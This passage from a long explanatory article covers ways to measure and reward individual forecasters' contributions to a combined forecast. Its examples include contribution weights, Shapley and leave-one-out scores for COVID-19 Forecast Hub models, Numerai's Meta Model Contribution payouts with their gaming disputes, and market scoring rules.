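where d is the distance between the forecaster's probability and the others' average. On question 2 of the example, C scored 84 and the average of A and B scored 51, a lead of 33. C's forecast was 0.3 away from theirs, which adds 2/3 × 100 × 0.09 = 6. The total is 39, and dividing by three gives C's contribution of 13.

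A forecaster's contribution is therefore their accuracy relative to the crowd plus a bonus for differing from it. If two forecasters are equally accurate on the same questions, the one whose forecasts differ more from the others' contributes more.

The bonus helps explain why some economists in the European data had positive contributions despite low scores of their own. Of 76 economists with at least ten inflation forecasts, 59 had either both a positive contribution and a score above the uninformed 57.15, or neither. Another 15 had positive contributions although their own scores averaged only 51.0, about seven points below the crowd's and close to the average economist's score of about 52. Budescu and Chen describe these 15 as local experts, who relied on signals that were informative in some periods and misleading in others.

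Departing from the crowd can also earn credit that a forecaster doesn't deserve. In *Wisdom of the crowd*, a master's thesis by Heisig (2018), 181 people forecast 33 football matches. The forecasters with the highest contribution weights were not necessarily the most accurate. Contribution weights also penalized overly extreme forecasts less than accuracy weights did, probably because extreme forecasts are usually far from the average and the formula rewards that distance, which offsets part of the penalty. Neither kind of weighting significantly beat the plain average, though Heisig notes that the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

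The first study's comparison with accuracy weights was also somewhat unfair. The 420 volunteers chose their own questions and answered only 23 each on average, so a raw accuracy score partly measured how easy those questions were. Contribution adjusts for this by comparing each forecaster with others on the same question, but an accuracy score can make the same adjustment. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, report growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, which suggests that a well-designed accuracy score should also find good forecasters.

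*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026), a reanalysis of the Good Judgment Project, supports this. Martin combined forecasts on 303 questions, giving more weight to people who updated often and had been accurate relative to others on the same questions. Martin then recalibrated the average by moving it away from 50%, so that 80% became about 89%. This aggregate was better than any of the study's machine-learning models at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Martin did not test contribution weights, and none of the six methods in Budescu and Chen's first study recalibrated the average. Some of Budescu and Chen's gain may have come from correcting an average that was too close to 50%, which recalibration can do without choosing between forecasters.

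### The forecast combination puzzle

A more general objection to any weighting by past performance is that equal weights often do better. Statisticians call this the forecast combination puzzle. According to *The Simulacrum* (2026), the standard explanation is that the gain from unequal weights is often too small to make up for errors in estimating them.

Contribution weights look vulnerable to this problem because individual contributions are small. In the European inflation data, the consistently good economists added an average of 0.17 points each on a scale of 100, and the consistently poor ones subtracted 0.13. A few lucky quarters could change someone's measured contribution from negative to positive.

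One reply is that choosing whom to include requires less precision than setting exact weights. Wrongly dropping someone whose true contribution is close to zero does little harm to the group forecast, and the remaining forecasters can be weighted equally. This fits Budescu and Chen's finding that selection accounted for most of their gain. An organizer can also introduce the weights gradually. Heisig started with a plain average and moved to full contribution weights by the tenth match, without making the forecasts less accurate.

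The puzzle also has exceptions. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights did worse than most of the alternatives. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), whether performance weights improved forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths depended on the method used to fill in missing forecasts. With one method, the weights improved the forecasts of a crowd of computer models and worsened those of a crowd of people, and with another they did the reverse.

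Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, tested the version of Budescu and Chen's method that gives all positive contributors equal weight. They used Walmart sales forecasts from a public competition and economic forecasts from a US survey of professionals. The table shows how much this method and two others reduced error compared with a plain average. The second method, from *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, estimates each forecaster's accuracy but assumes the same error correlation for every pair, so there are far fewer numbers to estimate. The third is Su and colleagues' own.

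| Forecasts | Positive contributors | Common correlation | Su and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart sales, 5 teams | −3.25% | −0.83% | 2.26% |
| Walmart sales, 15 teams | 0.90% | 2.27% | 4.53% |
| Walmart sales, 50 teams | 2.47% | 4.18% | 6.22% |
| US GDP growth | −1.13% | −0.48% | 4.08% |
| US unemployment | −48.27% | −0.40% | 5.73% |
| US inflation | −5.01% | −2.18% | 2.53% |

Selecting positive contributors helped when there were many teams, some of them weak enough to drop, but hurt when there were only five. It also did worse than the plain average on all three economic indicators. The very large loss on unemployment came entirely from forecasts of the current quarter, and for the next quarter the selected forecasters did slightly better than the plain average. Su and colleagues suggest that past performance was a less reliable guide in the economic survey because its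 members came and went.

Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) also model accuracy and correlation directly in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*. They estimate each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty, and use both to account for shared errors. On 180 questions answered by 85 people, their method had a better Brier score than related methods, including ones that treat forecasters as independent and become overconfident.

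Su and colleagues treat disagreement differently from Budescu and Chen. Their method starts with weights based on past accuracy and error correlation, then reduces the weight of anyone whose current forecast is far from the consensus. They acknowledge that an outlier may have valuable private information, and rely on the forecaster's record to limit the reduction. Martin similarly holds that forecasts far from the consensus are usually poor, but that one from an otherwise accurate forecaster may contain information the rest of the crowd lacks and should get more weight.

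## Ranking pandemic models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Contribution scores, which had been used to weight people in forecasting tournaments, were used to rank computer models during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Over 90 research groups took part. By May 2022 they had submitted more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the hub combined the latest forecasts into a single forecast, called the ensemble, which the CDC used in its official communications.

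The ensemble was more dependable than any of its members. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths up to October 2021. The ensemble had 39% less error than a simple baseline that projected the latest count forward, and the best individual model had 37% less. The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

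### The weighted interval score

Teams submitted each forecast of deaths as 23 quantiles, which are values that the count should stay below with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. The log score needs a complete probability distribution, so *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) sets out scores that work with quantiles and intervals. The hub used one of these, the weighted interval score (WIS).

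Two quantiles form an interval. The 25% and 75% quantiles, for example, enclose the middle 50% of the forecast. An interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 deaths when the actual number is 30. The interval is 20 wide and the outcome misses it by 10. The formula multiplies the miss by 4 for a 50% interval, so the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. For a 95% interval the multiplier is 40, because outcomes should rarely fall outside it.

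The WIS combines the scores of all the intervals with the error of the median. With a median of 50 and only the interval above, the WIS would be about 16.7, where lower is better. The WIS is a proper scoring rule. If a team put all its quantiles at one number, the WIS would equal the distance between that number and the outcome, so a score of 20 is as bad as a single-number forecast that is off by 20 deaths.

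### Two measures of contribution

Kim and colleagues (2024) reversed the sign of the WIS and calculated two scores for each model, its leave-one-out contribution and a modified Shapley value that gives groups of every size the same total weight.

With ten models, the original Shapley formula gives a tenth of the weight to each group size from zero to nine. Kim and colleagues leave out the empty group, so sizes one to nine each get a ninth. The formula usually gives the empty group a value of zero, which would have counted as a perfect forecast because zero is the best possible WIS.

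When the empty group is left out, the modified values of n models sum to n/(n − 1) times the ensemble's improvement over its average member. In the earlier example of A, A′ and B, the group was worth 10 and its average member 5⅓, so the modified values summed to 3/2 × 4⅔ = 7. The modified values therefore divide the benefit of combining forecasts rather than the ensemble's total accuracy. Accurate models still tend to score well because they improve the groups they join.

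### What makes up a leave-one-out contribution

For single-number forecasts, a plain average and squared error, Kim and colleagues split the leave-one-out contribution into four terms. With e(i) for model i's error, and j and k for the other models,

LOO(i) = −e(i)²/n² − (2/n²) Σ e(i)e(j) + c Σ e(j)² + 2c Σ e(j)e(k)

where c = (2n − 1)/[n(n − 1)]² and the last sum counts each pair of other models once. The table applies this to the two newcomers from the opening example, who joined three advisors with errors of −6, −4 and −5.

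| Term | Newcomer at +7 | Newcomer at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own error | −3.06 | −0.25 |
| Errors shared with the others | +13.13 | −3.75 |
| The others' own errors | +3.74 | +3.74 |
| Errors the others share among themselves | +7.19 | +7.19 |
| Contribution | 21.00 | 6.94 |

A model's own squared error always lowers its score, but the formula divides it by n², so this penalty is small in a big group even when the error is large. The product e(i)e(j) is positive when two models err on the same side of the truth and negative when they err on opposite sides. The newcomer at +7 gets most of its credit from these products, while the newcomer at −2 loses credit because it errs on the same side as the others.

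The terms for the others' errors are the same for both newcomers. They add up to (2n − 1)/n² times the squared error of the group without the newcomer, or 7/16 × 25 ≈ 10.9 here. They therefore measure how much room the group has to improve, and any newcomer looks more valuable in a group whose members make the same mistakes.

The formula is exact only for squared error, but Kim and colleagues found similar patterns when they simulated quantile forecasts and scored them with the WIS. In one simulation, they kept two forecasters too low, by 1 and 0.5, and varied the bias of a third. The third forecaster was the most important when it was somewhat too high. Once it was too high by more than about 2, the forecaster that was too low by 1 became the most important, because its low forecasts now offset the third's high ones.

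Another simulation varied the third forecaster's uncertainty. The outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, but the first two forecasters were overconfident and gave standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7. The third was the most important even with a standard deviation as high as about 2.4, which is far too wide for a forecast used alone. Averaging the quantiles averaged the standard deviations, so the third forecast's extra width corrected the others' overconfidence.

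### The least accurate model in Massachusetts

Kim and colleagues examined four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly deaths in Massachusetts from nine models that submitted every week in 2021. Over the year, the more accurate models generally contributed more, but in the week ending 25 December the least accurate model contributed most. That model, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI, had a WIS of 123.4, compared with 38.5 for UMass-MechBayes and 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was the only one of the nine to predict too many deaths, and only its removal lowered the ensemble's central estimate to below 150 deaths, further from the truth.

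A contribution like this could reflect skill. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. A model that reliably erred in the opposite direction would repeatedly improve the ensemble, even if its own forecasts were poor.

One week is too little evidence that DELPHI was such a model, and over the whole period that Cramer and colleagues studied, it had only 1% less error than the baseline. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) shows how quickly a model's advantage can disappear. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave subsided, and within weeks it had the worst score.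 JHUAPL-Bucky also predicted growth early in the Omicron wave, then overshot near the peak. When Ray and colleagues calculated the best model weights for each week in hindsight, they found that one week's weights were only weakly related to the next week's.

DELPHI's contribution in December therefore looks more like luck than skill. Showing skill would require finding that its errors were opposite to the other models' on average over several waves.

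There is better evidence that some combinations of models keep working well. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (2024) compared choosing models for a small ensemble by their individual records with choosing them by their record as a group. Choosing by the group's record was better for 89.8% of ensemble sizes and improved forecasts by 6.1% overall. The chosen ensembles performed similarly in the selection period and the later test period.

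A model's usefulness may also vary predictably with the stage of an outbreak. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* describes an ensemble that used the models' past rankings under different transmission conditions and outperformed traditional ensembles on simulated outbreaks. Ray and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the hub, with weights that depend on recent trends.

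### Ten models over two years

The main study by Kim and colleagues covers all 50 states for 109 weeks, from November 2020 to November 2022, with forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Of 56 models, they kept the ten that submitted more than 90% of the possible forecasts. They gave each missing forecast the worst score any model got on that prediction.

| Model | Forecasts missing | WIS (lower is better) | Modified Shapley value | Leave-one-out contribution |
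|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 0% | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 6.4% | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 4.9% | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 5.5% | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| CU-select | 3.7% | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 8.3% | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 4.1% | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 0% | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 5.5% | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
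| PSI-DRAFT | 8.3% | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

More accurate models mostly contributed more. The accuracy ranking has a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by modified Shapley value and 0.83 with the ranking by leave-one-out contribution. The three least accurate models are also the bottom three on both measures of contribution.

Kim and colleagues point out two exceptions. Karlen-pypm contributed more than BPagano-RtDriven despite a slightly worse WIS, and USC-SI_kJalpha contributed more than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID although its WIS was about six points worse. They conclude that a less accurate model can add a perspective that the others lack.

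The differences in contribution are small, and the study reports no margins of error for them. Removing any one model would not have worsened the ensemble's score by as much as one point. Each of the ten models made up to 21,800 forecasts, but these are far from independent, because a new wave can cause similar errors in many states at once. Because the scores are measured in deaths, large states and severe weeks also influence them the most.

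### Missing forecasts

Missing forecasts strongly affect these comparisons. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once leaving out the missing forecasts and once giving each one the average score for that prediction. The table shows how the exceptions change.

| Comparison | Worst score | Left out | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS, Karlen-pypm and BPagano-RtDriven | 41.2 and 40.2 | 33.1 and 40.2 | 35.5 and 40.2 |
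| Modified Shapley value, USC-SI_kJalpha and MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 1.23 and 1.06 | 1.65 and 1.74 | 1.68 and 1.72 |
| Leave-one-out, USC-SI_kJalpha and MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 0.21 and −0.21 | 0.41 and 0.10 | 0.42 and 0.10 |
| Modified Shapley value, CU-select and MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 1.64 and 1.06 | 1.98 and 1.74 | 1.95 and 1.72 |
| Leave-one-out, CU-select and MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 0.24 and −0.21 | 0.39 and 0.10 | 0.39 and 0.10 |

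Without the penalty for missing forecasts, the first exception disappears, because Karlen-pypm is then both the most accurate model and the largest contributor. USC-SI_kJalpha stays ahead of MOBS-GLEAM_COVID on leave-one-out but falls slightly behind it on the modified Shapley value. Kim and colleagues don't highlight the most robust exception, which is that CU-select is less accurate than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID but contributes more on both measures, however missing forecasts are treated.

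Filling gaps with the worst contribution can even reward a model for not submitting. In the earlier flu example, from the software paper by Kim and colleagues, two of the three models miss one of the four predictions. PSI-DICE improved the ensemble on all three predictions it made, by an average of 37 hospital admissions. Giving it the worst contribution on the fourth, −182, lowers its average to −18. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH made the ensemble worse on all three of its predictions, by an average of 75. The prediction it missed was an easier one, on which the worst contribution was only −19.5, so filling that gap raises its average to −61.

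If missing forecasts are left out of a team's average, the team could protect that average by skipping difficult weeks. An organizer who plans to publish contribution rankings should therefore decide in advance how to treat missing forecasts and check whether other rules would change the ranking.

### Why the two measures can have opposite signs

Three models in the main study, MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, RobertWalraven-ESG and the baseline, have positive modified Shapley values but negative leave-one-out contributions. The penalty for missing forecasts explains this for the first two, whose leave-one-out contributions are positive without it. The baseline has no missing forecasts, and its two values have opposite signs under all three treatments of missing forecasts.

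Kim and colleagues explain that adding value is harder when all the other models are already in the ensemble. Suppose nine models are unbiased and have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, and a tenth has an error variance of 2.5. If the tenth joins one other model, the variance of the average falls from 1 to 0.875, so the tenth contributes 0.125. If it joins all nine, the variance rises from 0.111 to 0.115, a contribution of −0.004. The tenth model helps a group of k of the others only if its error variance is below 2 + 1/k. Its modified Shapley value is about +0.008, because the large benefit of joining a single model outweighs the slight harm of joining bigger groups.

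The modified Shapley value would be more relevant than the leave-one-out contribution if the organizer expected many of the other teams to drop out.

Small groups can also make the modified Shapley value unstable. With ten models, pairs receive as much total weight as the full ensemble, and one very bad forecast has a large effect on the average of two. Kim and colleagues checked for this in the Massachusetts data by comparing the week in which the nine models' contributions were most alike with the week in which they were most different. Group size hardly affected a model's contribution in the first of these weeks, but it strongly affected some models' contributions in the second. Removing one or two other models generally left leave-one-out contributions stable.

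The software can also give every group the same weight, whatever its size. With ten models, pairs together receive about 2% of the weight and the full ensemble receives 0.2%, down from 11% each. Mid-sized groups get most of the weight because there are more of them. Equal weighting is the default when a user asks for all subsets, so anyone who wants the version closer to the Shapley value has to select it.

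### Too many groups to score

Calculating leave-one-out contributions for ten models requires 11 ensembles per prediction, the full one and one without each model. The modified Shapley value requires 1,023, and each additional model roughly doubles that number. In 2021, the Hub received forecasts of deaths from an average of about 41 models each week, for which the Shapley value would require about 2.2 trillion ensembles per prediction. On a personal computer, the software took more than 20 minutes to process more than 12 models, even with only five predictions.

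One way round this would be to average a model's contributions over a random sample of orders of arrival instead of all of them, ignoring those in which the model comes first. A thousand orders of 41 models need at most 41,000 ensembles per prediction. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

Researchers already use approximations for the related problem of dividing a single model's prediction among its input variables. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that faster approximations have made it feasible to average Shapley values over whole datasets. The hub software has no sampling option, so leave-one-out is the practical choice for a large ensemble.

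### Contribution to which ensemble?

All of Kim and colleagues' results describe contributions to an equally weighted mean, but the hub had stopped using one before the main study began. According to Ray and colleagues, the hub switched to a median in July 2020 because software errors and faulty data sometimes produced wild forecasts that ruined the average. In November 2021 it switched its forecasts of deaths to a weighted median that gives more weight to models with good recent scores.

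The difference matters most for models like DELPHI. Removing the highest of nine forecasts moves the median from the fifth lowest to halfway between the fourth and fifth lowest, however high the removed forecast was. DELPHI's large error would therefore have brought it no more credit than a small error on the same side, and a low weight could have reduced its influence further.

The software by Kim and colleagues can repeat the analysis with a median or with a linear pool, which averages the models' probabilities instead of their quantiles. Suppose one model predicts 100 deaths and another 200, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 10. The quantile average and the linear pool both have a mean of 150, but the quantile average has a standard deviation of 10, while the linear pool's is about 51. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains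 that the linear pool preserves the variation between models, whereas the quantile average cancels it as if it were sampling error. A dissenting model can therefore contribute to a linear pool by making the forecast suitably uncertain, even if it doesn't move the mean closer to the truth.

Kim and colleagues released the package in July 2026 on CRAN, the main public library for the statistical language R. It handles forecasts given as single numbers, quantiles or category probabilities. It also reads the standard data format of the hubverse, a set of shared tools that 31 forecasting hubs were using by March 2026. Those hubs can now calculate contributions from the files they already collect, but their organizers still have to choose settings that match the ensemble they publish.

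## Paying for contribution in Numerai and in prediction markets

Kim and colleagues calculated the pandemic models' contributions after the forecasts were in, so no team could change its forecasts to raise its score. Advisors who expect to earn money from their contribution have a reason to change what they report. Suppose advisors A, B and C each put the chance of an event at 50%, D believes it is 70%, and the aggregate is the plain average. An organizer pays D more when the aggregate's Brier score is lower. If D honestly reports 70%, the average is 55%. If D reports 100%, the average is 62.5%, which is closer to what D believes. By D's own estimate, the aggregate's expected Brier score is 0.2325 after the honest report and 0.2156 after the exaggerated one, so D expects to earn more by reporting 100%.

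Paying D its leave-one-out contribution doesn't remove its incentive to exaggerate. Without D, the aggregate scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, so measuring D's contribution against that fixed score leaves its best report unchanged. Exaggerating raises D's expected contribution from 0.0175 to 0.0344. The Brier score is proper for someone who reports the aggregate directly, but D's report has only a quarter of the weight in the aggregate.

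In a plain average of n advisors, the best report for an advisor who believes q, when the others average m, is

q + (n − 1)(q − m)

with a limit of 0% or 100%. An advisor in D's position who believed 55% would therefore report 70%, and an organizer who saw that report could not tell whether it was honest or exaggerated.

Exaggeration can improve the aggregate when only one advisor does it. If B, C and D all believed 70%, and each reported 100% expecting the others to say 50%, the average would be 87.5%. Honest reports would average 65%, which is much closer to 70%.

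### Numerai's Meta Model

Numerai is a hedge fund that trades on outsiders' predictions. It gives participants free, disguised stock-market data, and they submit predictions from their own machine-learning models. Numerai's *Alien Stock Market Intelligence* (2022) describes how the fund averages thousands of these submissions into the Meta Model, a single set of predictions for about 5,000 shares. An optimizer then turns the Meta Model into a portfolio that stays within risk limits.

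Participants can stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, on their submissions. The Meta Model weights submissions by stake, so a submission with no stake has no influence. Participants earn more NMR for a positive score, and Numerai destroys, or "burns", some of their stake for a negative one. According to Numerai's *Staking*, the risk of loss separates serious predictions from noise. Because many participants leave their winnings staked, the payment rule also changes the weights in later rounds.

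The main contribution score is Meta Model Contribution (MMC). According to Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)*, the calculation has three steps:

1. Rank the shares in the submission and in the Meta Model, and convert both rankings to a bell-shaped scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Remove the part of the submission that the Meta Model predicts.
3. Take the covariance of the remainder with the target, which reflects how the shares later performed. For numbers that average zero, the covariance is the average of their products.

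This example uses four shares and skips the ranking step. The Meta Model rates the shares 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the target turns out to be 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. A participant submits 1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −1.4. The submission's covariance with the Meta Model is 0.6, so the Meta Model accounts for 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6 of the submission. Subtracting these values leaves 0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and −0.8. Multiplying the remainder by the target gives 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4. The MMC is the average of these products, 0.1.

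| Submission | Ratings | Covariance with target | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | 0.395 | 0.040 |
| Copy of the Meta Model | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| The participant's submission | 1.4, −0.2, 0.2, −1.4 | 0.325 | 0.100 |
| Only what the Meta Model lacks | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The same result comes from a shorter formula:

MMC = submission's covariance with the target − (similarity to the Meta Model × Meta Model's covariance with the target)

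Similarity here means the submission's covariance with the Meta Model. The participant's submission therefore has an MMC of 0.325 − 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.1. MMC is proportional to the rate at which the Meta Model's correlation with the target would rise if the submission got slightly more weight.

The last row has the highest MMC and by far the lowest accuracy. It earns more than a perfect forecast because most of the perfect forecast repeats the Meta Model. The fund has good reason to want such a submission, because mixing 75% of the Meta Model with 25% of the last row gives 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, which is exactly proportional to the target.

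The ranking step stops participants from exaggerating by submitting bigger numbers, but they can still raise their MMC by leaving out what they share with the Meta Model, much as D gained by reporting 100%. As in D's case, the danger is that the combined prediction gets worse. If two participants submitted the last row and each got a weight of 25%, the mixture would be 1, 0, 0 and −1. Converted to the same scale, its covariance with the target is 0.354, lower than the original Meta Model's 0.375.

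### How Numerai changed its payment rule

For years, Numerai paid participants according to their submissions' correlation with the target. In 2020 it tested a leave-one-out version of MMC, which removed each participant from the Meta Model and measured how much worse it performed. Numerai's *MMC(2)* replaced this with the version that scores the remainder, to push participants more directly to improve the fund's performance.

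| Rule started | What Numerai paid for |
|---|---|
| Before 31 May 2020 | Correlation, plus a leaderboard bonus |
| 31 May 2020 | Correlation or 2 × MMC, as the participant chose |
| 9 April 2022 | 0 or 1 × correlation, plus 0, 1 or 2 × True Contribution, as the participant chose |
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × correlation + 3 × MMC (2 × MMC by the end of 2025) |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × correlation + 2.25 × MMC |
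| 28 August 2026 | 3 × correlation + 15 × MMC |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × neutral correlation + 32 × neutral MMC |

The numbers in different rows are not directly comparable, because Numerai also changed the target, the staking system and the limits on gains and losses.

Numerai's *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* gave three reasons for the first MMC payments: steadier earnings, more money for the participants who contributed most, and fewer opportunities for gaming. Numerai recalculated past earnings and found that 84 of the top 100 participants would have earned more under MMC, compared with 37 of those ranked 200 to 300. The recalculation used past submissions, so it couldn't show how participants would respond to the new rule.

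In 2022, Numerai replaced MMC with True Contribution, which measured a submission's effect on the portfolio's returns. Numerai's portfolio optimizer limits exposure to any single feature of the data, such as one characteristic of a company. A submission that relied heavily on one feature could therefore correlate well with the target and earn large payments while hardly affecting what the fund bought.

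Numerai first tried to calculate True Contribution by leaving out one participant at a time. With that method, identical submissions got different scores if their stakes differed, and a submission with no stake always scored zero. The final version calculated how much the portfolio's return would change if a participant's stake rose slightly. Numerai did this 100 times, each time dropping a random half of the stakes, and averaged the results. Repeating the whole procedure gave scores with a correlation of 99.5%. This shows that the calculation is reliable, but not that a participant who scored well in one round would do so in the next.

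The new score changed some rankings considerably. One participant ranked very high on True Contribution but much lower on correlation. Another had staked 765 NMR, then worth $22,000, on a model with a much lower True Contribution than some of their unstaked models. Numerai expected participants in this position to move their stakes, which would improve the Meta Model.

The improvement did not come as planned. By the time Numerai announced the rule for the 2024 season in *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, the Meta Model and the fund had performed poorly for a year, yet stakes had returned an average of 30.65%. Many of the largest stakers had persistently negative True Contribution but had chosen to earn money only on correlation. These results are poor evidence against True Contribution as a score, because the stakers it was meant to discourage could opt out of it.

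Numerai gave other reasons for dropping True Contribution. The score depended on the optimizer's settings, which sometimes changed and differed between the company's two funds, and participants could not calculate it themselves. Rewarding correlation was also no longer very useful, since Numerai's own benchmark models already correlated well with the target. The company wanted to pay for MMC alone and said it hoped that weak participants would stop staking.

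Participants objected that paying only for MMC would make people retrain their models every round to "farm whatever residuum is left". Another participant predicted that, without a reward for accuracy, the Meta Model would swing back and forth as people chased its latest errors. This is the overshooting in the four-share example. Numerai eventually kept a smaller payment for correlation. This lessens the problem because a submission loses part of that payment if it leaves out everything it shares with the Meta Model.

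Numerai (2026) raised both weights in January, and in August it moved from a 20-day target to a 60-day one. The current rule uses "neutral" scores. Numerai (2026) announced similar scores for Signals, a contest in which participants use their own data, and said that it removes a submission's exposure to known risks before scoring it.

Suppose a submission has a neutral correlation of 0.02 and a neutral MMC of 0.005. Its weighted score is 8 × 0.02 + 32 × 0.005 = 0.32, so the participant gains 32% of the stake for that round. Since 64 rounds are open at a time, this is about 0.5% of everything the participant has staked. Numerai scheduled a penalty to start on 14 November 2026 for submissions that change too much from one round to the next (high churn), because the fund cannot trade on them profitably. At a churn of 0.2, twice the permitted level, the participant would keep 54% of the gain.

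### Gaming and complaints

The clearest case of gaming involved the leaderboard bonus. In October 2019, three accounts each staked 40 NMR on the same day. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* reports that their scores added up to zero in every round, so the ordinary gains and losses largely cancelled out. The submissions were also very volatile, so one account was likely to rank near the top and collect the bonus. In less than six months, the combined stake grew from 120 to 222 NMR.

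Numerai first decided to ban the accounts and take back their earnings. It then let the owner keep the money and, instead of banning the accounts, excluded them from the bonus for its remaining 100 days. It reasoned that the owner had taken some real risk by not rebalancing the stakes, and that it was the company's job to design a rule nobody could exploit.

Reversing a submission reverses its MMC, so two opposite submissions have scores that sum to zero. They can still make a profit together, because the current limits let a participant gain up to 200% of a round's stake but lose no more than 100%. If their weighted scores were 1.5 and −1.5, the first would gain 150% and the second would lose 100%, so the participant would profit without any forecasting skill. Scores that extreme may be too rare for this to matter, and the churn penalty reduces any such profit by cutting gains but not losses.

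Some participants complained about accurate submissions that lost money. In the forum discussion *MMC Calculation "Punishes" Originality During Meta-Model Burns*, one participant described submitting a set of predictions and its exact opposite. In a round when the Meta Model did badly, the opposite submission had a correlation of about +0.015 with the target but an MMC of −0.0027. The MMC was negative because the formula subtracts the submission's similarity to the Meta Model (−0.69) multiplied by the Meta Model's own correlation with the target (probably about −0.026), which gives 0.015 − (−0.69 × −0.026) ≈ −0.003.

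Giving a little weight to a submission that mostly reverses the Meta Model weakens the Meta Model's ratings without changing their order much. Only the part of the submission that isn't a reversal changes the order, and in that round it was slightly harmful. Replacing the Meta Model entirely with the opposite submission would have helped, but MMC measures only the effect of a small change in weight. People made similar complaints about True Contribution, which also ignores the part of a submission that reverses the Meta Model. A staff member replied in *The real problem with TC is Optimizer Misalignment* that this part was very unlikely to come from a good model.

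The main argument in that discussion was that True Contribution did not match the optimizer's objective. The optimizer maximized expected return minus penalties for risk and other costs, while True Contribution measured only return. Participants could therefore score well by pushing the optimizer to take more risk rather than by forecasting better. The staff member agreed to consider subtracting trading costs, but the critic wanted Numerai to subtract all the penalties.

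Other participants had more practical objections. One wrote in *Very, very strange TC behavior* that they had no idea how to design a model for a high True Contribution. Another complained in *TC Feedback* that every change to the data or the scores meant a new period of research and monitoring before it was safe to stake. A payment rule can improve submissions only if participants understand it and it lasts long enough for them to respond.

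The most basic complaint was about fairness. In *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, Numerai's staff argued that a submission with good correlation but no MMC contains nothing the company doesn't already have. A participant answered that if the Meta Model predicted the target perfectly, MMC would be zero for everyone, including the people whose submissions made it perfect. Both are right. The identical advisors A and A′ in the first section each had a leave-one-out contribution of zero, although the group needed one of them. MMC similarly shows the fund which submissions to give more weight, but it doesn't divide up the value that the submissions create together, as a Shapley value would.

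The participant also objected that the Meta Model in the calculation includes the submission being scored. Numerai's staff said that this made virtually no difference for most people because their stakes were so small, and that leaving each person out would prevent participants from calculating MMC themselves. Including the submission matters more for a large staker, who has to improve on a Meta Model that already contains much of their own work.

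Payment for MMC also disadvantages newcomers who start with standard methods. In *Numerai*, kenfus (2025) warns that most easy, ready-made solutions are already heavily used. The fund wants to discourage duplicates, but paying for MMC makes a participant's earnings depend on what everyone else submits.

### Market scoring rules

In the early 2000s, the economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule, a payment rule that rewards contribution without encouraging exaggeration. The market has one current probability, called the price, which each trader in turn can replace. After the outcome is known, each trader receives the log score of their new price minus the log score of the price it replaced. Suppose the price starts at 0.5, Ann moves it to 0.6, and then Ben moves it to 0.8.

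| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, 0.5 to 0.6 | ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 | ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223 |
| Ben, 0.6 to 0.8 | ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.288 | ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.693 |
| Total | 0.470 | −0.916 |

The payments add up to the log score of the final price minus that of the starting price, because the scores of the intermediate prices cancel. If the price starts at 0.5, the organizer can lose at most ln 2, or about 0.693, however many people trade. The organizer can raise the stakes by multiplying every payment by the same number.

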